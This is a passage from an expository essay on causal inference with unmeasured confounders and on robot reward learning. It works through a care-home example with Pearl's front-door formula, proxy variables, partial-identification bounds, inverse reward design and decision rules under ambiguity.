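Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, and k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can move. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down, so the two are close and β̂ is large. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup is an inefficient way to lower it, and β̂ is small. The robot then updates its weights:

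new weights = old weights − α × p × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The constant α sets the speed of learning, and p, which ranges from 0 to 1, rises with the probability that the push concerned a known feature. The minus sign is there because the weights measure cost. The robot learns as usual when p is 1, but when p is 0 it treats the change in its features as random noise around the planned path and leaves the weights unchanged.

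Twelve people each gave the robot arm deliberate corrections, and the researchers then varied which features the robot had when it interpreted them. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher for corrections to features the robot had than to features it lacked. Corrections to features it lacked still noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every correction would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

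In the main study, twelve participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that always learned at full strength (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes from the cautious robot, but they did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task as they wanted or for understanding what they wanted. With so few participants, ten of them from technical backgrounds, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is what one would expect from a method that keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not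 teach it what the correction meant.

The robot has an advantage over the manager because a push it cannot explain looks odd, while nothing in the attendance records does. An equation with only the class and an error term reproduces 0.60 and 0.40 exactly, so a rule of learning less from poorly explained data would never apply.

The robot can run into the same difficulty. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Twelve people guided it to keep the cup away from their bodies, and the robot again had no feature for this. From one starting position, no combination of its features explained the demonstrations well, and its confidence was low, as it should have been. From another, some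 of the paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop on the table, and for these the robot became confident that the person wanted the cup kept away from the laptop. Pooling all twelve demonstrations lowered its confidence, because several people had ignored the laptop, but the robot still rated the laptop explanation somewhat more likely than the others.

More varied data would help in such cases, but the researchers regard the problem as fundamental. The more a robot can represent, the more likely it is that some combination of its features will fit whatever a person does. They add that low confidence does not show whether a feature is missing or the assumption about how people choose their movements is wrong. The method assumes that people usually act efficiently but make random errors, and models of human preference often make a similar assumption.

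### Learning the missing feature

The obvious objection to discounting a correction is that the person made it for a reason. A woman who pushes a robot's arm away from her body has given the robot evidence about what she wants. If the robot treats her push as noise, it avoids a mistake but will come just as close to her next time. Bobu and her co-authors accepted this in 2018, writing that the robot should ideally identify the missing feature as well as detect that one is missing.

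*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a way to learn the missing feature. When the robot's confidence in its explanation of a push falls below a threshold, it asks the person for "feature traces". To teach it about the laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. The robot assumes that the missing feature falls steadily along each trace, allowing for some human error. It can therefore infer which of any two positions on a trace has more of the feature, so a few traces yield many comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons.

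The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the push it could not explain, and learns from it. It treats the correction as noise only until it has a feature that explains it, so the information in the push is not lost. In tests with a real arm and a user study in simulation, the method generalised better and needed less human input than a network that learned the whole objective from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method to a setting without corrections, where a person teaches the robot features one at a time and then how to combine them.

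An analyst could try something similar with trust by having the nurse rank residents from most to least trusting and the AI search its thousands of variables for a pattern that matches her ranking. This would work if the AI already tracks trust in some form nobody has found. Distance from a laptop is easy to learn because it can be calculated from positions the robot already measures. But if nothing in the AI's model varies with trust, no set of examples will teach it the feature.

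Later work on robots has focused on features that people demonstrate too little. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that detects such features, says in plain language which ones it is unsure about, and requests demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot learned people's preferences significantly better with these requests than with random ones. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs people's attention to the uncertain features while they compare options. It starts from a list of candidate features, which designers might write by hand, learn from data or get from a language model. A language model could easily suggest "trust" for such a list, but the AI would still need a way to compute a resident's trust from what it measures.

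## The case for treating it as an unobserved common cause

People usually keep a concept because it explains several things. The nurse uses trust to explain who joins the class and who recovers, and she would probably also use it to explain who takes their tablets and who sleeps well. A trait that affected only recovery would hardly need a name, since she could just say that some residents recover more easily than others. So if the AI's model lacks one of her concepts, the analyst should expect that concept to affect several of the remaining variables, and would need to justify assuming that their noise terms are independent.

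The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. An analyst who allows for a confounder that doesn't exist gives up an answer she could have had, but if she assumes independence and trust is a confounder, she repeats the manager's mistake and recommends a class that harms people. Allowing for a confounder still has a serious drawback, because the records alone no longer show whether the class helps. How good a choice it is depends largely on whether she can find that out some other way.

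### Drawing a hidden cause

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, requires error terms to be independent of each other. An omitted factor that influences two or more variables would violate this, so it must be added to the diagram as an unmeasured (latent) variable.

In his opening example, farmers fumigate their soil against eelworms to grow more oats. They insist on choosing which plots to treat, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody knows. That population is strongly correlated with this year's, so treated and untreated plots differ from the start. Pearl draws the unknown population as a hollow circle with dashed arrows. He shows that the effect of fumigation on the harvest can still be calculated from the treatment, the yield and eelworm measurements at three points in the season.

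The two-headed arrow is shorthand for the hollow circle, and *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) still uses it this way. The shorthand loses some detail. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) notes that the statistical models attached to such diagrams generally allow some distributions that the original hidden-variable model rules out. But with the shorthand, the analyst doesn't have to decide how many levels of trust there are.

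### One set of records, two opposite effects

If the analyst accepts the nurse's probabilities, she can average over trust:

P(Y = 1 | do(x)) = P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1) × P(T = 1) + P(Y = 1 | x, T = 0) × P(T = 0)

This gives the familiar 0.45 with the class and 0.55 without it, an effect of −0.10.

Without those probabilities, she has only the records, and the manager's equation, Y = 1 if V < 0.4 + 0.2X, fits them just as well. In that model, nothing is confounded and the class has an effect of +0.20. Pearl points out that an effect is proven not to be identified if two sets of equations both fit the diagram and the observed distribution but disagree about the effect, as these two do. The manager's model fits the analyst's diagram because a two-headed arrow allows a common cause without requiring one.

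The manager's model leaves trust out, but a model that includes trust as a confounder can also disagree with the nurse's. Suppose trusting residents join with probability 0.8 and distrusting ones with probability 0.2, as before, but two thirds of the trusting residents recover and one third of the others, whether or not they attend. The records would again show recovery rates of 0.60 in the class and 0.40 outside it, even though the class has no effect. A larger sample could not tell these models apart. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. For m pairs of variables, each with an ordinary arrow and a two-headed arrow between them, it constructs a different model for every string of m bits. All 2ᵐ models have the same diagram and the same observational distribution.

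### Measuring what lies between the class and recovery

One way to recover the effect is to measure how the class acts on recovery. Suppose that it slows recovery only by tiring people, and that the AI's model records fatigue F. Three quarters of those in the class are tired and one quarter of the others, regardless of trust. Recovery then has probability 0.35 + 0.5T − 0.2F, which gives the same recovery rates as the nurse's original table. The AI can see these rates without knowing anything about trust:

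| | Not tired | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| In the class | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Not in the class | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Pearl's front-door formula combines two effects that the analyst can identify from the records. The effect of the class on fatigue is unconfounded, so she can read it directly from the share of residents who are tired, which is 0.75 in the class and 0.25 outside it. The effect of fatigue on recovery is confounded, because attendance is linked to both, but she can remove the confounding by comparing tired and rested residents separately inside and outside the class and then averaging. Half of the residents attend, so the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.40 if everyone were tired and 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.60 if no one were. Enrolling everybody would make three quarters of them tired, giving a recovery rate of 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45. Enrolling nobody would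 give 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.55. These results match the nurse's figures without using trust in the calculation.

To see why trust drops out, start from an expression that includes it. Write f for a level of fatigue and t for a level of trust:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_f P(f | x) Σ_t P(y | f, t) P(t)

The inner sum is the problem, since nobody has measured t. The first step is to split P(t) by attendance, as Σ_x′ P(t | x′) P(x′), where x′ is the attendance the resident actually chose. Among residents with the same attendance, fatigue is unrelated to trust, so P(t | x′) equals P(t | x′, f). Among residents with the same fatigue and trust, attendance makes no further difference to recovery, so P(y | f, t) equals P(y | x′, f, t). After both substitutions, summing over t gives P(y | x′, f), which is in the records:

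P(y | do(x)) = Σ_f P(f | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, f) P(x′)

*Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding* (2023) gives two proofs, one of which also starts from a sum over the hidden variable.

The two substitutions depend on three conditions, which Pearl states in terms of the diagram. Attendance must affect recovery only through fatigue, nothing unmeasured may influence both attendance and fatigue, and any confounding between fatigue and recovery must run through attendance. His example is smoking and lung cancer, where tar in the lungs is the intermediate variable and a hidden gene might cause both the craving to smoke and the cancer.

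Small violations can give the estimate the wrong sign. If the class also raised the chance of recovery by 0.15 because residents enjoyed the company, its true effect would be +0.05, but the formula would still give −0.10 because it counts only the effect that passes through fatigue. Trust could also bias the estimate if trusting residents told the instructor when they needed a rest and so ended up less tired. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses proxy variables to address that case, in which the intermediate variable is itself confounded.

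*An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) adds that each level of the intermediate variable must include both treated and untreated people, and reports that empirical researchers have rarely used the method and social scientists hardly ever. This is probably because few intermediate variables plausibly carry an entire effect. An AI that tracks thousands of variables may have better candidates than a survey does, but it would find it just as hard to show that no part of the effect bypasses them.

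### Two traces of trust

The analyst can also look for proxies, which are measured variables that trust influences. Suppose the AI's model records whether a resident leaves their door open (Z) and whether they have given the staff a spare key (W). Trusting residents leave the door open with probability 0.9 and have given the staff a key with probability 0.6. For distrusting residents, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. Neither proxy is accurate enough to serve as the abstraction map's value for trust.

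It seems natural to adjust for the door as if it were trust, by comparing attenders and non-attenders with the same kind of door and averaging over the home. That gives an effect of about +0.14, better than +0.20 but still with the wrong sign. The second proxy removes the rest of the error:

| | Gave a spare key | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| In the class, door open | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| In the class, door shut | 0.30 | 0.40 |
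| Not in the class, door open | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Not in the class, door shut | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Within the class, both columns depend only on the share of the group that trusts the staff, and both rise linearly with it. The two door groups therefore give two points on a line relating keys to recovery. In this example, the recovery rate is always 0.10 above the share who gave a key in the class, and 0.20 above it outside the class. If everyone attended, the class would have the same mix of residents as the whole home, where 35% gave a key, so its recovery rate would be 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45. If nobody attended, the rate would be 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55.

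Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, prove the general result. For yes-or-no variables, their formula is equivalent to this one, where z₁ is an open door and z₀ a shut one:

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | z₀, x) + [P(w) − P(w | z₀, x)] × [P(y | z₁, x) − P(y | z₀, x)] / [P(w | z₁, x) − P(w | z₀, x)]

The analyst doesn't need to know how often trusting residents hand over a key, and may never learn it from the method. Kuroki and Pearl's earlier method, in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (2014), had to determine that error rate first. According to Miao and colleagues, it therefore also had to assume that the key had no influence on recovery. Their own method allows such an influence.

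The method also requires that, among residents with the same level of trust, the key be unrelated to the door and to attendance. This would fail if residents who worry about burglars shut the door and keep the key even though they think highly of the staff. Among residents with the same trust and attendance, the door must also be unrelated to recovery, which might not hold if an open door lets someone notice a fall sooner. In *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions*, Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2024) stress that some of the key assumptions can't be tested with data, and they work out how much error violations cause in linear models.

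One requirement that can be checked is that doors and keys are correlated both inside and outside the class, because otherwise the denominator in the formula is zero. The proxies also need at least as many categories as the hidden variable, so a yes-or-no key would generally not be enough if trust had three levels that mattered. And they have to reflect everything that confounds the class with recovery. If physical strength also confounds them, an open door and a spare key will not account for it.

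Suitable proxies may be easier to find than these conditions suggest. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) points out that two outcomes with the same hidden cause can serve as proxies for each other, provided they are otherwise unrelated. If trust affects both recovery and how often residents join the others for dinner, the dinner records could serve as a proxy when studying recovery. With a single proxy, Miao and his co-authors can sometimes test whether the treatment has any effect, but they cannot estimate its size. The test requires either the treatment or the outcome to have more categories than the hidden variable, depending on what the proxy influences.

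### Abstraction between models with hidden causes

Applying causal abstraction to the original problem requires a version that allows hidden causes. Englberger and Dhami (2025) provide one in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. They build coarse diagrams from detailed ones by merging or deleting variables. A merged variable keeps all the arrows of its parts. When they delete a variable, they draw arrows from its causes to its effects, and they permit this only if it has at most one effect. Trust has two effects, so the analyst cannot delete it.

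She can instead keep trust as a hidden variable in the diagram. Englberger and Dhami restore the hidden causes behind the two-headed arrows, simplify the full diagram with their two rules, and then hide those causes again. They prove that do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for working out the effects of interventions, remains valid in the coarse diagram, so any conclusion derived with it there also holds in the detailed model. Anand and colleagues had already proved this for merging variables alone.

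The nurse's model and the AI's can share a diagram in which a two-headed arrow joins the class and recovery, along with whatever follows from that diagram. Each measured variable in the coarse diagram must still correspond to something in the detailed one, so trust can appear only as a hidden cause.

Merging variables can create a loop in the coarse diagram. If the analyst groups all of a resident's heart-rate readings together, for example, the early readings may influence attendance, which may influence the later ones. Yvernes (2025), in *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*, extends the calculus to groupings that create such loops. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) proves that, when grouping creates no loops, an effect identified in the coarse diagram is also identified in the detailed one, and a formula for the first can be turned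 into a formula for the second. But an effect identified in the detailed diagram may not be identified in the coarse one. If the nurse treats fatigue and recovery as one thing, "health", her diagram no longer supports the front-door calculation, although the AI's detailed model still does. An analyst who finds an effect unidentified at the nurse's level should therefore check the detailed model before concluding that the effect can't be identified.

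### Whether the hidden variable is trust

The front-door and proxy methods estimate the effect of the class without recovering trust. To include trust in the model, the analyst might fit a hidden yes-or-no variable H to the records. Among residents with the same level of trust, attendance, open doors and spare keys are unrelated. Together they supply seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: the share of residents with H = 1, and two rates for each of the three traces. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to show that three such variables are enough, except at parameter values that have probability zero. The analyst would find one group that attends with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. If the groups differ in trust, this settles the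 dispute between the two nurses in favour of the first.

When there are more hidden groups, having as many numbers to fit as unknowns doesn't guarantee that the unknowns can be recovered. Allman and her co-authors cite a model with three hidden groups and four yes-or-no measurements. It has 14 unknowns and 15 numbers to fit them with, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns produce the same data.

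Even in the best case, the labels are arbitrary. The analyst could call the trusting group H = 1 or H = 0, and the model would fit the records equally well. If trusting residents are H = 0, people join with probability 0.8 − 0.6H and recover with probability 0.8 − 0.5H − 0.1X. The class has an effect of −0.10 under either labelling, so a manager who only wants to know about the class can ignore the choice. But if someone tells the AI that trust is valuable and the AI wrongly takes H = 1 to mean trust, it would try to make residents distrust the staff. Newer methods have the same limit. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, under its conditions, the hidden variables are fixed except for their order and the labels of their levels.

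The obvious reply is that the nurse can show which group is which by labelling very few residents, if the two groups really do differ in trust. Suppose the analyst knows which group each resident belongs to, and the nurse judges each resident correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The majority of five judgements would then identify the groups correctly about 94% of the time.

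With many hidden variables, the analyst also has to find the one that matches trust. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) give a method for this in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*. It predicts each human concept from all the learned variables at once, with a penalty that removes most of them from the prediction. It then chooses the one-to-one matching in which the matched variables have the most weight. For the linear version, they prove how many labelled examples are enough to find the right match with high probability.

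The proof assumes that the human concepts correspond to the true causal variables, which is in doubt for trust. It also limits the correlation between learned variables. In the simplest version, no two may have a correlation above about 0.07, but trust and attendance have a correlation of 0.6. These conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and in experiments the method worked well even when the learned variables did not separate the concepts perfectly. Even with labels, however, a model can confuse a concept with something that often accompanies it. Fokkema and colleagues describe a model trained on pictures from Switzerland that learns to associate cows with mountains. Similarly, a nurse who tends to think well of people who come to class could teach the AI a version of trust that is partly attendance, which would mislead the staff once they made attendance compulsory.

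### A confounder that nobody can change

Even if the labels work and the analyst's hidden variable really is trust, a confounder is still exogenous, so nothing else in the model affects it. When she averaged over trust to get 0.45, she assumed that half of the residents would still trust the staff after being forced into a strenuous class. If compulsion reduces that trust, the true rate is lower, and a two-headed arrow cannot represent the loss. Proxies measured before the change cannot reveal it either, since they reflect trust when attendance was voluntary. To include the loss, she would have to add an arrow from compulsion to recovery, much as removing trust from the staffing example added arrows from staffing to trust's effects. The case for a confounder therefore rests on how trust links attendance to recovery, and leaves open whether the staff's actions affect trust.

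## The case for leaving it as a free parameter

When the analyst averaged over trust, she used the nurse's figure that half the residents trust the staff. If nobody has measured trust, that figure is a guess, and so is any recovery rate that depends on it. She could instead leave the share unspecified, work out the answer for every possible value, and accept only the conclusions that hold for all of them. A probability distribution is a claim about the world, so supplying one without evidence means making up a fact that the decision may depend on.

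### Three kinds of ignorance about trust

The analyst might not know whether a particular resident trusts the staff, what share of residents do, or how trust affects attendance and recovery. Suppose she keeps only the nurse's equation for recovery, which gives a probability of 0.3 + 0.5T − 0.1X. The class lowers that probability by 0.10 whether T is 0 or 1, so she can advise any resident against it without knowing whether they trust the staff.

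She doesn't need to know p, the share of trusting residents, either. If compulsion leaves trust unchanged, enrolling everybody gives a recovery rate of 0.2 + 0.5p, and enrolling nobody gives 0.3 + 0.5p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the rate with the class runs from 0.20 to 0.70 and the rate without it from 0.30 to 0.80. These ranges overlap, but p has the same value whichever policy the staff choose, and at every value the class lowers the recovery rate by 0.10. She should therefore compare the policies at each value of p, because comparing the ranges could make the ranking look uncertain.

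Not knowing how trust and the class combine is more serious. Suppose the class lowers a trusting resident's chance of recovery by 0.30 and raises a distrusting resident's by 0.10. The average effect is then 0.10 − 0.40p, where p is the share of residents who trust the staff. If half do, the effect is −0.10 as before, but if fewer than a quarter do, the class helps on average. If p is left open, the analyst can no longer say whether enrolling everybody is better than enrolling nobody.

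### What the records show on their own

Now suppose she gives up the nurse's equation as well and keeps only the records. Half of the residents attended, and 60% of them recovered. Enrolling everybody would not change the outcome for these residents, but nobody knows how the other half would have fared in the class. Let q be the share of them who would have recovered. Similarly, let r be the share of attenders who would have recovered without the class. Then:

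- Recovery rate if everybody enrols = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5q = 0.30 + 0.5q
- Recovery rate if nobody enrols = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5r = 0.20 + 0.5r

Since q and r can each be anything from 0 to 1, the recovery rate is between 0.30 and 0.80 with the class and between 0.20 and 0.70 without it. The effect of the class is between 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 and 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60. Bounds of this kind go back to Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). The econometrics blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) derives them in the same way, by separating what the records contain from what can't be observed.

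For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range is always 1 wide and always includes zero. The records rule out half of the possible effects from −1 to +1, but they are never enough on their own to tell whether a treatment helps.

The nurse's model corresponds to q = 0.30 and r = 0.70, and the manager's equation to q = 0.60 and r = 0.40. An analyst who wanted to be neutral might give q and r uniform distributions between 0 and 1. Both would then average 0.5, giving recovery rates of 0.55 with the class and 0.45 without it. The nurse's model gives the reverse, 0.45 with the class and 0.55 without it. The analyst would recommend the class based on distributions she chose because she had no evidence about q and r.

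### Assumptions that narrow the range

The analyst can narrow the range with assumptions that are easier to defend than a full distribution. For example, the analyst could assume that trust is the only confounder and that it raises both attendance and recovery by unknown amounts. Residents who stayed away would then recover in the class no more often than those who attended, so q is at most 0.6. By the same reasoning, r is at least 0.4. The effect is then between −0.40 and +0.20, and the manager's estimate is the top of that range.

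Another assumption limits how far any hidden factor can move a person's chance of treatment from the average. Watson and Beckers (2026) suggest it in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* to narrow bounds on counterfactuals, but it also narrows the range for the class's effect. In the nurse's model, trust moves the chance of attending by 0.3, from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. Suppose no hidden factor moves it further. The 30% of residents who attended and recovered each had at most a 0.8 chance of attending, so at least 0.30 / 0.8 = 37.5% of residents would recover if everybody enrolled. Another 30% stayed away and did not recover, and the same calculation shows that at least 37.5% would fail to recover if nobody enrolled. At most 62.5% would then recover without the class, so its effect is at worst −0.25. Similar reasoning gives +0.50 at best.

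With a limit of zero, attendance is effectively random and the effect is +0.20. Once the limit exceeds 0.1, the class could be harmful. So anyone who recommends the class from the records alone has to believe that no hidden factor moves attendance by more than 0.1.

The staff could also run a lottery. Suppose they flip a coin for each resident to decide who gets a personal invitation, and find the following:

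| | Attended and recovered | Attended, did not recover | Stayed away and recovered | Stayed away, did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Not invited | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The coin makes the two groups alike, so the results from each apply to the whole home. The invited group shows that between 39% and 69% of residents would recover in the class. The upper figure assumes that the 30% who stayed away would all have recovered there. The group without invitations shows that between 31% and 61% would recover without the class. The effect is therefore between −0.22 and +0.38, provided that an invitation affects recovery only through attendance. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* attributes this approach to Manski and compares it with one by James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil, which requires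 stronger assumptions about how people choose.

| What the analyst assumes | Effect of the class |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the records | −0.40 to +0.60 |
| Trust is the only confounder and raises attendance and recovery | −0.40 to +0.20 |
| Hidden factors move the chance of attending by at most 0.3 | −0.25 to +0.50 |
| Invitations are random and affect recovery only through attendance | −0.22 to +0.38 |
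| The nurse's equation for recovery is correct | −0.10 |
| Trust is independent noise | +0.20 |

### Models with sets in place of probabilities

Finding bounds by hand is impractical in larger models. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl turned the task into a search over types of people. The home has eight types, defined by whether a resident attends, whether they would recover in the class, and whether they would recover without it. Residents who attended and recovered make up 30% of the home, but the records don't show how many of them would have recovered anyway. A computer can try every split consistent with the records and report the smallest and largest effects. The largest effect, +0.60, occurs if everyone who attended and recovered needed the class to recover, everyone who stayed away and did not recover would have recovered in it, and it makes no difference to anyone else.

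*Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) generalises this approach. A credal network is a diagram of variables in which a set of probability distributions replaces each single distribution. For a causal model, the sets contain every distribution over the exogenous variables that would reproduce the records. The network gives a single number if the effect is identified and an interval if it isn't. It does not need the structural equations, because the exogenous variable can range over every way an outcome could depend on its causes. An expert who judges one type of person to be more common than another can add that judgement as a constraint.

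Their drug trial example, taken from Balke and Pearl, seems to give too narrow a range for the effect, which defeats the purpose of leaving the quantity open. They report an effect between −0.23 and −0.21 and regard Balke and Pearl's range of −0.23 to −0.15 as a looser approximation. But a population with an effect of −0.15 can match every figure from the trial, so the wider range appears to be correct.

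Approximate methods can also produce intervals that are too narrow. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) proves that calculating the bounds exactly is hard even for fairly simple diagrams, and proposes sampling models that fit the data. The sampled interval always lies inside the true one, so an AI that required a conclusion to hold throughout the sampled interval could accept a conclusion that fails in part of the true interval.

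*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) leaves probabilities out of its basic version. Each equation gives a set of possible values, and a statement about an intervention can be true in all of the resulting outcomes or only in some. Suppose an untreated patient dies of a condition that treatment sometimes cures. In a standard structural causal model, there is a fact about whether treatment would have saved her, even if nobody knows it. In Beckers's model, treatment might or might not have saved her, and there need be no further fact. Applied to the home, this basic version would allow every resident either to recover or not, whether or not they were in the class, so it could not rank the two policies. Watson and Beckers add probabilities, but they prove that allowing irreducible chance doesn't narrow the bounds unless one also restricts how that chance works.

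*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that even some simple nondeterministic models cannot be extended into deterministic ones using only realistic variables. If so, adding realistic detail to a model will not always remove its randomness. The paper briefly discusses what this could mean for causal abstraction but leaves that question to future work.

In causal abstraction, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, search for an abstraction map that works for every distribution over the exogenous variables within a chosen distance of the one they estimated from data. The distance between two distributions depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. At a distance of zero, the map only has to work for the estimated distribution. As the distance grows, the requirement approaches uniform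 abstraction, where the map must work for every distribution.

On noisy images of coloured digits, the average error was 215 with the distance the theory recommends, compared with 471 for the best competing method. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 297 and 320, but they varied so much between test runs that the difference may not mean much. In simpler tests without added noise, a map fitted only to the estimated distribution was slightly more accurate, as one would expect if robustness requires giving up some accuracy.

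The method could handle uncertainty about the share of trusting residents if trust had a translation. But it assumes that each model's exogenous inputs are independent, so it does not protect against unobserved confounders such as trust.

### Choosing between ranges

When the range includes both benefit and harm, the manager needs a decision rule that works without probabilities. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best option in the same circumstances. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) applies both rules to a choice between two treatments known only by their lower and upper bounds.

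If the analyst has only the records, maximin favours enrolling everybody, because the recovery rate would be at least 0.30 with the class but could be as low as 0.20 without it. Minimax regret favours the same policy, because enrolling everybody could lose at most 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, while enrolling nobody could lose up to 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. According to the nurse's model, this policy is wrong. The bounds favour the class because its members recovered more often, and the analyst has no information that would let her attribute this to trust.

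If the manager can treat residents differently, the minimax-regret choice is to enroll a random 60% in the class. The share kept out is the largest loss from enrolling everybody divided by the sum of that loss and the largest loss from enrolling nobody, 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.40. This split reduces the largest possible loss to 0.24.

The manager could also keep letting residents choose. She knows from the records that this gives a recovery rate of 0.50, so it beats both compulsory policies under maximin, and it could lose at most 0.30. Or she could enrol a random fifth of the residents and let the rest choose. This has the same largest loss as the 60/40 split, 0.24, so the two policies tie under minimax regret, but its recovery rate could be no lower than 0.46, compared with 0.26 for the split. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that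 such ties are common when the data cannot identify the effect, so the manager may need a second criterion.

### A robot that avoids unfamiliar ground

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses worst-case planning to deal with something a robot's designer forgot. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function, which scores possible paths, and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her function doesn't penalize, so it may drive into the lava if it follows the function literally.

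Their method treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants in the places she had in mind. None of her maps contained lava, so a reward function that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour in testing, and the robot should consider both possible. Formally, the robot starts with a prior distribution P(w) over the weights w that Alice might really give to the features of a path. It then updates on the function she wrote:

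P(w | written function) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average of the features along the paths her function produces in testing, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) corrects for weights that would make every available behaviour look good. The robot samples weights from this distribution and chooses the path with the best score under the least favourable weights in the sample. Maximising the average score would be the same as planning with the average weights, so the robot would ignore its uncertainty.

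Inverse reward design is therefore only partly an example of leaving a parameter free. The prior determines which weights can appear in the sample, and after that their probabilities no longer matter. If the prior gives almost no probability to anything close to Alice's real preferences, planning for the worst case in the sample won't protect her.

In simulations with 5% lava, the robot reliably avoided it when it had a sensor that distinguished lava from other terrain. In a harder version, the robot had only fifty numbers describing each square, and it still mostly avoided lava if Alice had defined her reward directly on those numbers. All the methods did much worse when she instead used a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Even then, lava produced different readings from other terrain. If nothing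 in an AI's model of the home varies with trust, the AI can't distinguish a policy that destroys trust from one that doesn't.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If staying put scores zero under every set of weights, the robot will move only if moving scores above zero under all of them. If a certain path scores zero instead, the robot will favour that path. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors tried several reference points, and typical behaviour from the test maps worked best, probably because the new maps were similar to those. For the manager, the obvious reference point is the current voluntary arrangement.

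A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss good things, such as a pot of gold its designer never mentioned. The researchers expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, including planning for the worst reward at each step or over a whole path, and comparing each state with a baseline. Both papers still start from a probability distribution over what the designer might want.

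### Does leaving it open lead to paralysis?

If the range of possible outcomes is too wide, a cautious rule may not favor any option. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* notes that when both options are uncertain and could be arbitrarily bad, typically every decision rule satisfies maximin. The manager avoids this problem because recovery rates cannot fall below zero and she knows how the voluntary arrangement performs. But if she also cared about harms whose size she could not bound, every policy might have an equally bad worst case.

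Maximin can also make evidence useless, because in a standard randomised experiment it recommends the same treatment whatever the results (*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, 2022). Minimax regret usually does better. For a choice like the manager's, with a yes-or-no treatment and no assumptions about who chose it, she could estimate the bounds from a small sample and randomise accordingly. Her largest expected loss would be no greater than if she knew the true rates in the records. But minimax regret may also recommend the same treatment whatever the results if people differ on a continuous characteristic such as age and nothing limits how differently people of similar ages respond.

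A defender of free parameters can reply that the width of the range is useful information. The manager can see from a range of −0.40 to +0.60 that the records don't support compulsory enrolment, and that she might learn more from a lottery. Using a distribution instead would have given her a definite recommendation without any better evidence.

### When learning more widens the range

A stranger problem is dilation, in which a precise probability widens into a range whatever one learns. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) describes two patients, Oreta and Tang. A coin toss decides which of them gets treatment I and which gets treatment II. Before the toss, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is one half, by symmetry. After the toss, however the coin lands, that probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, because nobody knows which treatment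 is better or how the two patients differ.

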